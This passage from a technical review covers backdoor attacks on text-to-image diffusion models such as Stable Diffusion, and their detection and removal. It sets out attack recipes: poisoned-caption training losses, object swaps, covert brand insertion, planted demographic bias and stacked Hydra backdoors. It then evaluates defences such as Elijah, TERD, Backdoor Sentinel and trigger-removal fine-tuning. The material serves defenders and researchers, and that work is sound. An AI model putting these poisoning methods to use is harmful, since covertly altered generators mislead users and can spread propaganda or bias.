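A checker can find rare words, look-alike characters and unusual whitespace by examining a single prompt. Rare words are visible in a prompt log. Software can find look-alike characters by listing each letter's script and flagging words that mix alphabets, which even people who write in two languages seldom do. Listing each character's code also reveals extra spaces and zero-width characters.

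A common phrase used as a trigger doesn't stand out in any one prompt, but a collection of prompts and pictures may show the same wrong object whenever the phrase occurs. A sign of a structural trigger is that a small edit to the prompt changes the picture drastically. Adding "small" before "cat" should barely alter the picture, so it is suspicious if the edit changes the Eiffel Tower to a cat. Prompts close in meaning to a semantic trigger tend to reveal it by occasionally setting it off, as when an astronaut sometimes appears in pictures of gardens and butterflies.

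The easiest trigger to find in an uploaded picture is a visible patch. A watermark may be invisible, but a checker can test for one by rotating the picture slightly and submitting it again. If the original produces an unrelated image and the rotated copy produces the requested edit, something in the pixels probably caused the difference. This test would not expose a style trigger, because rotating a Van Gogh imitation doesn't change its style. A sign of a style trigger is that pictures of different subjects in the same style all produce the same image. With ControlNet, the checker should also look at the computed map, because a logo too faint to notice in the picture can appear there as a clear outline.

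## What the attacker can make the model produce

How much harm a triggered backdoor does, and how likely anyone is to notice it, depend on the target, which is the output the attacker wants. In text-driven models, targets include a single stored picture, a patch of pixels, an object, a brand, a style, and a slight shift in how the model depicts a group of people.

### One image or one patch

The narrowest target is a single image. The caption backdoor that Chou and colleagues put in Stable Diffusion returns the same picture whatever else is in the prompt, so comparing pixels is enough to measure its success. A user who triggers it twice will know that something is wrong, because a working generator doesn't return identical pictures for different prompts.

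BadT2I, the attack introduced in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, gave attackers a wider choice, letting them change a patch of pixels, an object or a style. The attacker alters the denoiser and controls its training, either as a contractor training the model for the victim or as the publisher of a model that others will fine-tune. Its experiments date from 2023 and used only Stable Diffusion, so the results are dated, but later attacks have kept its basic design.

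For the patch, the attacker pastes a small picture into ordinary training images and adds the trigger to their captions. The loss is

$$\lambda\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{tr})-\epsilon\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the noisy latent of a patched image, $c_{tr}$ encodes its caption with the trigger, and $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen, clean copy of the denoiser. The first term is the ordinary training loss on patched images. The second trains the altered model to match the clean copy's predictions on clean captions.

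The teacher preserves normal behaviour better than further training on clean pictures would. The two networks are identical when training starts, so the second term is zero and rises only when the backdoor changes the model's predictions on clean inputs. Ordinary training can change the model even without a backdoor, and it changed the quality scores of TrojDiff's clean baseline, which had none.

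### Swapping an object or adding a style

BadT2I's object backdoor replaces one thing in the picture with another. In the published example, the prompt "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" gives a cat in an umbrella when the trigger precedes it. The attacker collects captioned pictures of dogs and cats, 500 at most, from LAION, a large public collection of images from the web. In the cat captions, the attacker changes "cat" to "dog" and adds the trigger. The backdoor term is

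$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{b,t},t,c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr})-\hat\epsilon(z_{b,t},t,c_b)\rVert^2$$

where $z_{b,t}$ is a noisy cat picture, $c_b$ its true caption and $c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr}$ the altered one. The clean copy receives the cat picture with the true caption. The altered model receives the same picture with a caption about a dog, and has to make the same prediction. A second term covers dog pictures with untouched captions, so that a plain request for a dog still works.

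An attacker could not train the patch backdoor this way, because no prompt would make a clean model draw the patch. But a clean model can already draw cats, so the attacker only has to connect that ability to a new prompt. A few hundred pictures are enough, and the training can take as few as 2,000 steps.

This design also explains why the resulting pictures look so ordinary. Stable Diffusion runs the denoiser with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

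$$\tilde\epsilon(c)=\epsilon(\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that the altered model's prediction for the triggered dog prompt equals the clean model's prediction for the cat prompt, and its prediction without a prompt hasn't changed. Then $\tilde\epsilon$ is the same in both models at every step, and from the same starting noise, the triggered model produces exactly the cat that the clean model would have produced. Real training only approximates this, but a quality score can't be used to detect the attack, because the picture is wrong only in relation to the prompt.

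The style backdoor uses the same teacher. Given a triggered prompt, the altered model learns to copy the clean model's prediction for that prompt with the style added. The subject and scene stay as the user described them, and a user who didn't ask for a style may not see the result as an error.

### A brand in the picture

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *BAGM*, criticised attacks such as TrojDiff for producing preset images unrelated to the request. They designed their own attack for advertising instead. In their scenario, a fast-food company pays the developer of an image generator to add its branding to the images. When a prompt contains the word "burger", the company's brand is likely to appear, blended into the scene so that users don't object.

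Researchers collected about 1,400 pictures of McDonald's burgers, Coca-Cola drinks and Starbucks coffee, and attacked three image generators: Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. Their "surface" attack alters the tokenizer, their "shallow" attack alters the text encoder, and their "deep" attack alters the network that makes the image.

Unlike in most other scenarios, the developer is a party to the attack and the trigger is a word that users type every day. The official release is itself backdoored, so comparing a download with it won't expose the backdoor. The trigger has to be common because an advertisement triggered by a secret word would reach nobody. False activation isn't a useful measure here, because the attacker wants unsuspecting users to set off the backdoor.

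Vice and colleagues report that their backdoors made the target outputs more than five times as common as usual. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a clean model trained on web pictures will sometimes draw a famous brand unprompted. Suppose a clean model draws the brand in 4% of burger pictures and the backdoor raises this to 20%. About a third of users who make five pictures with the backdoored model would then see no branding, because $0.8^5=0.33$. A tester who makes 20 pictures with each model should expect about four branded pictures from the backdoored model and one from the clean model, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100 pictures from each, the expected counts are 20 and 4, a difference of 3.6 standard errors.

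### Biases that no single picture reveals

A bias is an even broader target. Struppek and colleagues' trigger word "male" added the same attributes to every man in the picture, but an attacker could instead just make an attribute more frequent. A demographic bias might change the apparent sex or skin colour of people in a given profession, and a political bias might make one party's supporters look angry more often than another's. Vice and colleagues warn that manipulated generators could be used for propaganda.

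A prompt for "a doctor at a desk" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so a picture of a man and a picture of a woman both follow it faithfully. The attack exists only in the proportions. To find it, a checker has to make many pictures with the suspect model and with a clean one, count the attribute in each set, and compare the difference with its standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

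Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n$ is the number of pictures from each model. If the backdoor raises the share of men from 50% to 70%, the difference reaches three standard errors with about 100 pictures from each model. A rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,800. These counts are for one prompt, and the checker must already have guessed which prompts to try.

To tell whether someone planted a bias, the suspect model has to be compared with the clean base model rather than with equal shares or real-world statistics. Generators pick up biases from their training pictures without any attacker, so the output alone doesn't show whether a bias was planted. If both models draw doctors as men 80% of the time, the suspect model's publisher probably didn't add that bias.

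### Why a broad target is harder to notice

A backdoor with a narrow target produces the same content each time it is triggered, either a whole fixed image or a patch in one corner of pictures that otherwise differ. Averaging the triggered pictures pixel by pixel will expose a patch. Across 100 pictures of different subjects, averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of ten, so the subjects blur together while the patch stays sharp.

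Averaging a model's outputs does not reveal an object swap, because the substituted cats differ in pose, colour and position. The umbrella is still where the prompt specified, and only the animal is wrong. Detectors that look for repeated outputs are therefore better suited to backdoors that produce a fixed image. A person can still spot the wrong animal, but may put it down to the ordinary unreliability of image generators. Users are also unlikely to report a logo on a coffee cup as a bug.

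The table shows how the targets differ for a checker. The last column lists what a success rate can miss even when the judge is accurate.

| Target | What a batch of triggered pictures has in common | How to judge success | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | Everything | Pixel difference from the target | Little |
| Patch | The same pixels in the same place | Pixel difference within the patch | Damage to the rest of the picture |
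| Swapped object | A type of object that the prompt didn't ask for | Classifier, CLIP or a human rater | Whether the rest of the prompt survived |
| Brand | A logo or packaging, in some of the pictures | Brand recognition, compared with a clean model | How visible or natural the branding is |
| Style | A look | CLIP or a human rater | Whether the subject is still right |
| Bias | A shifted proportion | Counts, compared with a clean model | Biases that nobody thought to count |

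For an object or a style, a sound test needs to check both that the target is present and that the rest of the scene still matches the prompt. A backdoor that turns every triggered prompt into a close-up of a cat would score 100% on a cat classifier, the same as one that inserts a cat and keeps the rest of the scene, but it would be much easier to notice.

### Many backdoors in one model

Public models pass from person to person, so several people could each add a backdoor to the same one. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when these backdoors accumulate. Each backdoor ties one trigger to one kind of object. For instance, a prompt for sunglasses produces a sandwich when the trigger is present and normal sunglasses otherwise. The paper also describes a backdoor that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign. Such pictures could corrupt another system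 trained on them.

In the main experiment, eight attackers altered Stable Diffusion v1.5 in turn, each starting from the previous attacker's model. Together they planted 50 to 500 object swaps. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with six methods, including their own, Hydra, and all eight attackers used the same method in each run. The table gives human-judged results for prompts from LAION. Clean accuracy is the share of clean prompts for which the picture matched the request. In each pair of figures, the first is for 50 backdoors and the second for 500.

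| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | 100% | 18.7 |
| Hydra | 98.8% / 97.5% | 98.3% / 96.6% | 18.9 / 20.1 |
| Nightshade, a data-poisoning attack | 81.8% / 86.7% | 83.2% / 59.1% | 22.1 / 21.6 |
| Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack | 74.2% / 62.7% | 91.3% / 80.8% | 21.4 / 22.5 |
| BAGM | 67.5% / 58.6% | 75.0% / 58.3% | 21.1 / 21.6 |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% / 25.8% | 60.1% / 22.4% | 40.1 / 80.9 |
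| VillanDiffusion | 0% / 0% | 35.8% / 29.7% | 20.7 / 23.2 |

Every older method damaged the model, and with most of them, images from clean prompts got worse as backdoors accumulated. Wang and colleagues call this kind of breakdown "implosion", a term from earlier work on poisoning, and describe two causes. First, one word can become tied to several incompatible pictures, so each round of training undoes part of the last. Second, backdoors share the cross-attention layers, and when two of them direct attention to the same regions of the image, objects lose their shape and position.

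EvilEdit's formula gives a rough idea of how fast this builds up. If an unrelated word's vector has the same length as the trigger's and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it, one edit moves the word 10% as far as it moves the trigger. Moves in unrelated directions add up like a random walk, so 50 edits move the word about $0.1\times\sqrt{50}\approx0.7$ times as far as a deliberate backdoor would, and 500 edits move it about 2.2 times as far. By then, hardly any word would keep its original meaning unless EvilEdit's penalty terms protected most of the vocabulary.

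Hydra reduces the interference in two ways. It searches a list of rare words for triggers that move the prompt towards the target while disturbing other prompts as little as possible. It then trains the text encoder to keep the triggered prompts apart, before training the encoder and denoiser together. Some training examples pair the correct picture with a prompt containing a trigger that doesn't belong there, which teaches the model to ignore misplaced triggers. BadT2I's object loss has no term for this, so its training doesn't control how the trigger affects a prompt about, say, a horse. Replacing Hydra's chosen triggers with random ones, while keeping the same training, reduced its clean accuracy at 50 backdoors from 98.3% to 45.3%.

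Real contributors are unlikely to all use the same method, so Wang and colleagues also applied the six methods in turn to one model, dividing 50 swaps among them. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2% when the other five methods followed it, and was 97.9% when it came last. The older methods generally lost more when others followed them. A later backdoor can therefore weaken an earlier one, but this is not a reliable defence.

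Hydra also worked on newer models, with success rates of 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so the study doesn't show whether Hydra works on other generators.

Some of these results should be treated with caution. VillanDiffusion failed completely at 50 backdoors, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether its backdoors interfere with each other. Its caption backdoor worked in Chou and colleagues' own tests, where the target was a fixed image, and it may be poorly suited to object swaps. EvilEdit's figures are identical to the last decimal for all three sets of prompts in the study, so they can't be three separate measurements. Hydra did worse on ImageNet prompts, where its clean accuracy was 62.5% with 50 backdoors and, oddly, 91.6% with 500.

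The ImageNet results also show that FID can miss a large drop in accuracy on clean prompts. As the number of BAGM backdoors rose from 50 to 500, the share of clean prompts that the model drew correctly, as judged by human raters, fell from 67.0% to 28.3%. FID, which is computed without the prompts, rose only from 23.7 to 24.8.

### Success rates depend on the judge

A success rate combines the behaviour of the model with the mistakes of the judge. Let $p$ be the true share of triggered pictures that show the target. If the judge recognises a share $a$ of the real targets and wrongly reports a target in a share $b$ of the other pictures, the published rate will be

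$$\text{ASR}=a\,p+b\,(1-p)$$

If a backdoor works 80% of the time, the measured success rate is 72% with a strict judge ($a=0.90$, $b=0.02$) and 81% with a lenient one ($a=0.99$, $b=0.10$), even though the pictures are the same. On a clean model, which rarely draws the target, the lenient judge would still give a success rate of about 10%. A study that gives $a$ and $b$ lets readers calculate the true rate, $p=(\text{ASR}-b)/(a-b)$. Chen and colleagues provided part of this information for TrojDiff by reporting how many real horses their classifier recognised.

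Wang and colleagues judged every model with both people and CLIP similarity, and the results sometimes differed widely. For 500 BAGM backdoors and prompts from COCO, people found that 77.2% of the clean pictures matched the prompt, while the CLIP figure was 34.2%. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In tests that removed one part of Hydra at a time, the version with random triggers had a higher success rate than the version with ordinary training when people judged (92.5% against 85.0%), but a lower one when CLIP was used (81.7% against 91.7%).

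A CLIP score also needs a cut-off above which a picture counts as a match. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the 25th percentile of the scores for clean pictures, which puts a quarter of those pictures below it. But the clean model passed on 95.9% of the LAION prompts, so the cut-off must have come from a different set of pictures. Moving the cut-off would change every CLIP-based success rate in the study.

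Human judgments are not a perfect standard either. One annotator judged each picture, and each model's sample contained 100 pictures. If a model has 500 backdoors, that sample can cover at most a fifth of them, so some backdoors could never work even when the average is near 98%.

Different prompts also make it harder to compare results between papers. EvilEdit reached 100% in its own paper, which tested one backdoor with one short prompt and used an image classifier to score the results. The 78.3% in the Hydra study comes from 50 backdoors, varied prompts and human raters. Because the tests differ in all three ways, the gap between the figures can't be attributed to any one of them.

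*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built to make such comparisons fairer. It puts nine attacks and four defences into one framework, along with three tools for visualising what happens inside a backdoored model. It distinguishes three types of attack and five types of target. Classifier backdoors have only one type of target, a wrong label, so a single success rate was adequate for measuring them.

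Lin and colleagues list the usual measures for each type of target, then propose using a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about a picture, as the judge for all of them. They used GPT-4o. An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of objects, so it can recognise a cat but can't tell whether the umbrella is still there or whether the scene has become a watercolour. A multimodal model can answer all of these questions about the same picture. Lin and colleagues also retested BadT2I's patch, object and style backdoors, and scored attacks with both GPT-4o and a conventional image classifier. Because both judges rate the same attacks, readers can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the judge or the attack.

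A shared judge still makes mistakes, and it may make more for some targets than others. A language model that recognises objects well but styles poorly would make style backdoors look weaker than they are. The judge's answers can also change with the wording of the question or when the developer updates the model. Scores from the benchmark are therefore comparable with one another, but not with figures in the original papers or in a later study that uses a newer judge. A checker comparing a suspect model with published results should run the same judge and prompts on a clean copy and report both rates.

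## Searching a model for a backdoor and removing it

Finding a backdoor is hardest for a checker who has a model's weights but has no clean copy to compare them with and doesn't know the trigger. One approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to look for an input pattern that makes the suspect model behave as if triggered. Researchers first used it on classifiers, where the checker can take each label in turn and look for a small pattern that makes the classifier give every picture that label. An image generator has no labels, and the checker rarely knows what picture the attacker wanted, so the search needs some other sign of success.

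### The shift that a noise trigger causes

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) reports a sign of a backdoor in models whose trigger is a fixed pattern in the starting noise, as in BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Clean starting noise averages zero at every pixel, while triggered noise averages the trigger pattern $\tau$. The model has to remove this pattern bit by bit as it generates the picture, so part of the pattern should appear in the denoiser's predictions.

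On clean noise, those predictions average about zero. On triggered noise, they should average some multiple $\lambda$ of the trigger. The search therefore looks for the pattern that minimises

$$L(\tau)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb E_\epsilon[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert$$

It works as follows:

1. Choose a starting pattern $\tau$.
2. Draw a batch of random noise images and add $\tau$ to each.
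3. Run the denoiser once on each image, at the first step of generation, and average the predictions.
4. Adjust $\tau$ so that this average comes closer to $\lambda\tau$, then repeat from step 2.

The search needs no pictures and no knowledge of the target. A blank pattern also satisfies the equation, so the search has to avoid returning one.

An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for standard diffusion models. BadDiffusion adds a multiple of the trigger to the output the denoiser is trained to produce, and at the noisiest step this multiple is about $1/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_T})$. In the usual noise schedule $\alpha_T$ is 0.98, so the multiple is 0.50, which matches $\lambda$. TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict only the noise, so the multiple is zero, and with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the true trigger does not minimize the loss.

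Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, removed the need to guess. (They describe 0.5 as a compromise between TrojDiff's 0 and a value of 1 for BadDiffusion. The 1 is wrong for the usual schedule, but their objection holds for TrojDiff.) They build two noisy images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the same candidate trigger $r$ but different noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and minimise

$$\big\lVert\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_1,t)-\epsilon_1]-[\epsilon_\theta(x_2,t)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\rVert-\lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

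Each bracket is the difference between the denoiser's prediction and the noise that went in. In a BadDiffusion model this difference is half the trigger for both images, and in a TrojDiff model it is zero for both. Either way, the brackets cancel when $r$ is the true trigger. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the search away from the blank pattern.

The checker would need the attacker's target image to build $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Mo and colleagues prove that the choice of image matters less as more noise is added, so at the noisiest steps they can substitute random noise for the target and get a first estimate of the trigger. They then run a fast sampler on noise containing that estimate, treat the resulting image as the likely target, and use it to refine the trigger.

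### Is the recovered pattern a real trigger?

An optimiser always returns some pattern, even from a clean model, so the checker needs a second test. An and colleagues add the pattern to fresh noise, generate a batch of pictures and compute two scores. The "uniformity score" is the average distance between pairs of pictures, so it is low when the pictures are alike. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A backdoored model should score low on both because it produces the same sensible picture every time, whereas a clean model given unfamiliar noise tends to produce varied or grainy pictures.

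The checker uses known clean models to set each threshold for an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%. If the checker also has models with a different backdoor, they can train a small classifier to separate the two groups. An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models with 13 samplers and reported detection accuracy close to 100%.

The uniformity score assumes that the target is a single image, but TrojDiff can also make a model draw varied horses, and pictures of different horses may differ greatly pixel by pixel. Mo and colleagues therefore examine the recovered pattern instead of the pictures. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far triggered noise would be from clean noise. For a trigger that only shifts the mean, the divergence equals $\lVert r\rVert^2/2$, so a strong pattern gives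 a high score whatever the target looks like. They report that the test flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

That test depends on the trigger standing out from ordinary noise, unlike TrojFlow's single-image triggers, which an adapted TERD failed to recover.

A strange result from a clean model can also look like a backdoor. In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) searched for patterns that make a model's pictures more alike, and found such patterns, which they call natural triggers, in clean models too. Natural triggers usually produce pictures that mean nothing to a person and may be close to pure noise or plain black, so Diff-Cleanse penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of visual complexity, is extremely high or low. It then flags the model if at least half of the remaining pictures are near-duplicates according to an image encoder. An encoder can treat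 pictures of two different horses as similar, so it suits backdoors that target a class of image better than pixel distance does. Jiang and colleagues report nearly 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. The method relies on the attacker wanting a recognisable picture.

### How far to trust "nearly 100%"

Jiang and colleagues also say that Elijah failed to identify backdoors effectively in their experiments, although An and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) found that both Elijah and TERD worked when the poison rate was high and the trigger was simple, such as a white square. At low poison rates or with complex triggers, they had low detection accuracy and often failed to recover the trigger. High scores in the original papers are therefore poor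 evidence that either method would detect a more carefully chosen trigger.

Truong and Le's own method, PureDiffusion, uses more of the generation process. Elijah uses only the first denoising step because nobody had worked out how much of the trigger disappears at each later one. Truong and Le give three ways to calculate this, so that a candidate trigger has to match the shift at many steps. Because triggered pictures converge on one target, a second loss favors a pattern that pushes two generations, started from different noise, in the same direction at each step. PureDiffusion then tests both the recovered pattern and the pictures it produces. Truong and Le report near-perfect detection, including of triggers that the other two methods missed, but they considered only attacks on the denoiser.

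In some of Truong and Le's tests, the recovered trigger worked better than the attacker's original, so a checker should not dismiss a pattern just because it doesn't look like something an attacker would choose. The same search can also help an attacker strengthen a trigger, which they present as a second use of their method.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, measured the effect of the extra steps. Going from one step to three reduced the mean squared error between the recovered and true triggers from 0.156 to 0.018 and raised the share of models classified correctly from 92% to 99%. After recovering a trigger, their method, DIFFDEFEND, applies the same two picture scores as Elijah. With thresholds set using only clean models, accuracy ranged from 96.0% for one TrojDiff setting to 99.2% for one BadDiffusion setting. The search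 took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

There is a gap in Yang and colleagues' proof that only a backdoored model can bring their search loss to zero with a pattern that isn't blank. They assume that a clean denoiser's predictions average zero on clean noise, then treat them as averaging zero on noise with a pattern added, which does not follow. The natural triggers that Jiang and colleagues found are another reason to test a recovered pattern instead of taking its existence as proof of a backdoor.

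### Why prompts are harder to search

All of these searches change a noise image by tiny amounts and measure whether the loss falls. This doesn't work for text triggers, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. CLIP's dictionary has about 49,000 entries, so there are more than two billion ordered pairs alone. A checker could test common phrases, but would still need a way to recognise the backdoor's target. When a trigger combines text and an image, both parts have to be right. A method called TIJO searches for them together.

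Prompt triggers are harder to defend against than Mo and colleagues suggest. Their paper leaves these triggers aside because it considers cleaning the text encoder or looking at the outputs an easy defence. But VillanDiffusion's caption backdoor and EvilEdit both leave the text encoder untouched, so replacing it with the official one would not remove them. Looking at the outputs works only if someone has used the trigger.

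Semantic and style triggers have no single pattern to recover, and both Elijah and TERD missed Gungnir's Van Gogh trigger.

### Traces in the weights and the text encoder

Training a backdoor into a model can leave traces that a checker can find without the trigger. *STEDiff* reports that the gradients used to update the model's weights build up abnormally in parts of the model during backdoor training, which it calls the "enrichment phenomenon". It also finds that only some denoising steps matter much for planting the backdoor. Its detector models both patterns and reaches a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

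"Up to" describes only the best result. A checker also needs the false alarm rate on models fine-tuned for honest purposes, because teaching a model one character or style could plausibly concentrate the weight changes too. False alarms matter more for a weight test than for trigger inversion, which at least gives the checker a pattern to try.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, examined the text encoder. They planted Struppek and colleagues' attribute backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the style "black-and-white photo" as the target. Afterwards, even without the trigger, a prompt for a black-and-white photo of a cat could produce a colour picture, because the backdoor had damaged how the model processed the target style.

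Their measure of this damage is the semantic drift score, which compares a prompt's vector in the clean encoder with its vector in the suspect one:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)$$

Chen and Zhu computed this drift for 120 prompts related to the target and 120 similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". For the black-and-white backdoor, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the neutral ones on average. The ratio was 3.17 for a "blurry" target and only 1.50 for a dog. They explain the pattern as a local distortion, which arises because training pulls triggered prompts towards the target while holding clean prompts in general still. The distortion hardly changes scores on standard quality tests, which average over thousands of subjects.

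The drift also affected the pictures. For black-and-white prompts, the match between image and text fell significantly more than for neutral prompts ($p<0.001$). The dog backdoor showed no significant difference ($p=0.83$). The evidence is thin for Chen and Zhu's claim that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered. At the 5th percentile, the similarity score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the 1st percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Backdoors planted by Textual Inversion, which doesn't change the encoder's other weights, caused little damage to either group.

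This test needs a clean copy of the encoder, and a checker who has one can already see that the weights differ. Drift helps show what changed. When the checker compares the two encoders on ordinary prompts, a cluster of styles or objects with unusually high drift suggests a possible target, even if none of the prompts contains the trigger. A low score is weaker evidence, because object targets barely stood out.

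### Inconsistent noise predictions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for signs of a backdoor while the model is making a picture. On clean prompts, the denoiser's predictions change smoothly from one step to the next. When a backdoor takes over, it diverts the picture towards the target, and two neighbouring predictions differ more than usual. The measure is the mean squared difference between them:

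$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

The detector first records this value at each step for 500 clean prompts. It flags a new prompt as suspicious if the value at any monitored step is too many standard deviations above the clean average. It allows a wider margin at steps where clean prompts vary little, because a tight limit across many steps would cause false alarms. The detector needs access to logs of the predicted noise but not to the model's weights.

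This method requires someone to run a triggered prompt, but not to know which part of the prompt is the trigger. It can find such a prompt in a service's logs, but it can't determine whether an unused model has a trigger.

The tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4 used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Detection accuracy was 96.2% for VillanDiffusion's caption backdoor and over 90% for BadT2I's patches, but only about 75% for EvilEdit and for a DreamBooth backdoor. EvilEdit's figure may partly reflect a weak attack. The backdoor produced its target on 46.8% of triggered prompts, so a detector that flagged only those prompts would have scored 73.4%. A weak attack doesn't explain the DreamBooth result, since that backdoor worked 92.9% of the time. In both the EvilEdit and DreamBooth tests, the triggered prompts all asked for a dog or a dog toy and the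 clean prompts avoided dogs, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a dog prompt without the trigger.

Average accuracy was lower on newer models, at 78.5% on SDXL for four attacks and 81.1% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for two. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which predicts velocity instead of noise, Wang and colleagues compared the changing image itself from step to step.

The detector monitors only the earlier part of generation, when the overall layout forms. To test whether this leaves a gap, Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I backdoors only on the remaining steps, and these never worked. They conclude that the gap is harmless, but Gungnir's style backdoor worked more often than not when trained on only the last steps. A checker with complete logs should therefore examine every step. The clean baseline also has to use the same guidance scale, the setting for how strongly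 the prompt steers the image, because accuracy fell sharply when the scales didn't match.

### Removing a noise trigger

If an official clean version of the model exists, the simplest repair is to replace the suspect model with it. Removal methods are for owners who want to keep something that only their model can do.

An and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures does not remove these backdoors. Clean pictures never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

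A recovered trigger makes the training more direct. An and colleagues make a frozen copy of the backdoored model, which still behaves normally on clean noise, and use it as a teacher. Yang and colleagues use the same idea. Leaving out an optional term for ordinary training, their loss is

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

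where $\epsilon_f$ is the frozen copy. The first term makes the model respond to triggered noise as it would to the same noise without the trigger. The second holds its clean behaviour in place. Without a fixed teacher, the model could satisfy the first term by making its clean output resemble its triggered output. The checker doesn't need the original training pictures, because the model can generate its own clean examples. For Elijah, such examples worked about as well as having 10% of the real data.

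Yang and colleagues report that DIFFDEFEND cut the attack success rate from about 100% to 2%, compared with 13% after Elijah and 28% after direct fine-tuning. FID rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, so image quality hardly changed. These figures need some caution. The printed formula for the change in success rate divides by the rate after removal, which would give about −49 instead of the reported −0.98, so Yang and colleagues probably divided by the rate before removal. Their study also used 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, the same numbers as the Elijah study, so the two collections may overlap.

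Their test against an informed attacker is also weak. It adds the removal loss to the attacker's training, which trains the model both to produce the target and not to produce it for the same input. The attack failed, as one would expect, but the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker makes the trigger hard to recover.

Pruning removes parts of the network instead of retraining them. Jiang and colleagues prune whole channels, which are the parallel feature maps inside a layer. They assume that the channels that respond to the recovered trigger will also respond to the attacker's original. They typically removed 1% to 2% of the channels, then fine-tuned the model to restore image quality. They report that this reduced the backdoor's effect to nearly zero with minimal loss of quality. Removing individual weights often failed, and the backdoor came back during fine-tuning.

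Both approaches depend on the recovered pattern. If the search returns a natural trigger, or only one of several planted ones, the repair may leave the attacker's backdoor in place while the owner believes it is gone.

### Removing a prompt trigger

In a text-to-image model, a defender can erase the trigger as if it were an unwanted concept. UCE does this by editing the cross-attention weights, and ReFACT does it by editing the text encoder. Both methods require the defender to know which words to erase.

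Wang and colleagues' removal method does not require locating the trigger. They take one prompt flagged by their detector and have a language model write 100 longer prompts that contain it word for word, which keeps the trigger in each one. They then generate pictures from these prompts with the backdoored model and with a clean reference model, which shows what the prompts should produce. Training teaches the backdoored model to denoise the clean model's pictures correctly when given a triggered prompt, and pushes its predictions for the two sets of pictures apart. The training covers only the part of generation where the backdoor acts and takes about three minutes on one A100 graphics card.

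The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the FID on clean prompts. This FID compares images with those of a clean model instead of real photographs, so it can't be compared with most of the FID values given so far.

| Backdoor | No repair | ReFACT | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single-token trigger | 100% / 39.3 | 0.5% / 39.4 | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0% / 43.5 |
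| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 41.2 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0% / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 36.3 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 4% / 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% / 54.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 | 91.4% / 73.3 | 2% / 35.1 |

UCE's results against EvilEdit show why a low attack success rate isn't enough to judge a removal method by. EvilEdit makes the phrase "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. UCE removes the zebra by mapping the phrase to an empty one, but then the model doesn't produce a dog either, and clean images get much worse. Wang and colleagues' method instead learns from the dog pictures that the reference model generates.

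Its average FID barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because it worsened by 4 to 8 points for three backdoors but improved by almost 20 for DreamBooth. Huang and colleagues had found that DreamBooth backdoors badly damage a model's pictures of ordinary objects, so training towards a clean model's pictures may also have repaired some of that damage.

The repair also worked on SDXL, where the highest attack success rate after repair was 5.5%. The reference model was still Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the reference need not have the same design as the model under repair. In the v1.4 experiments, however, the reference was a clean copy of the base model, and an owner who had nothing special to preserve in the backdoored model could have used that copy instead.

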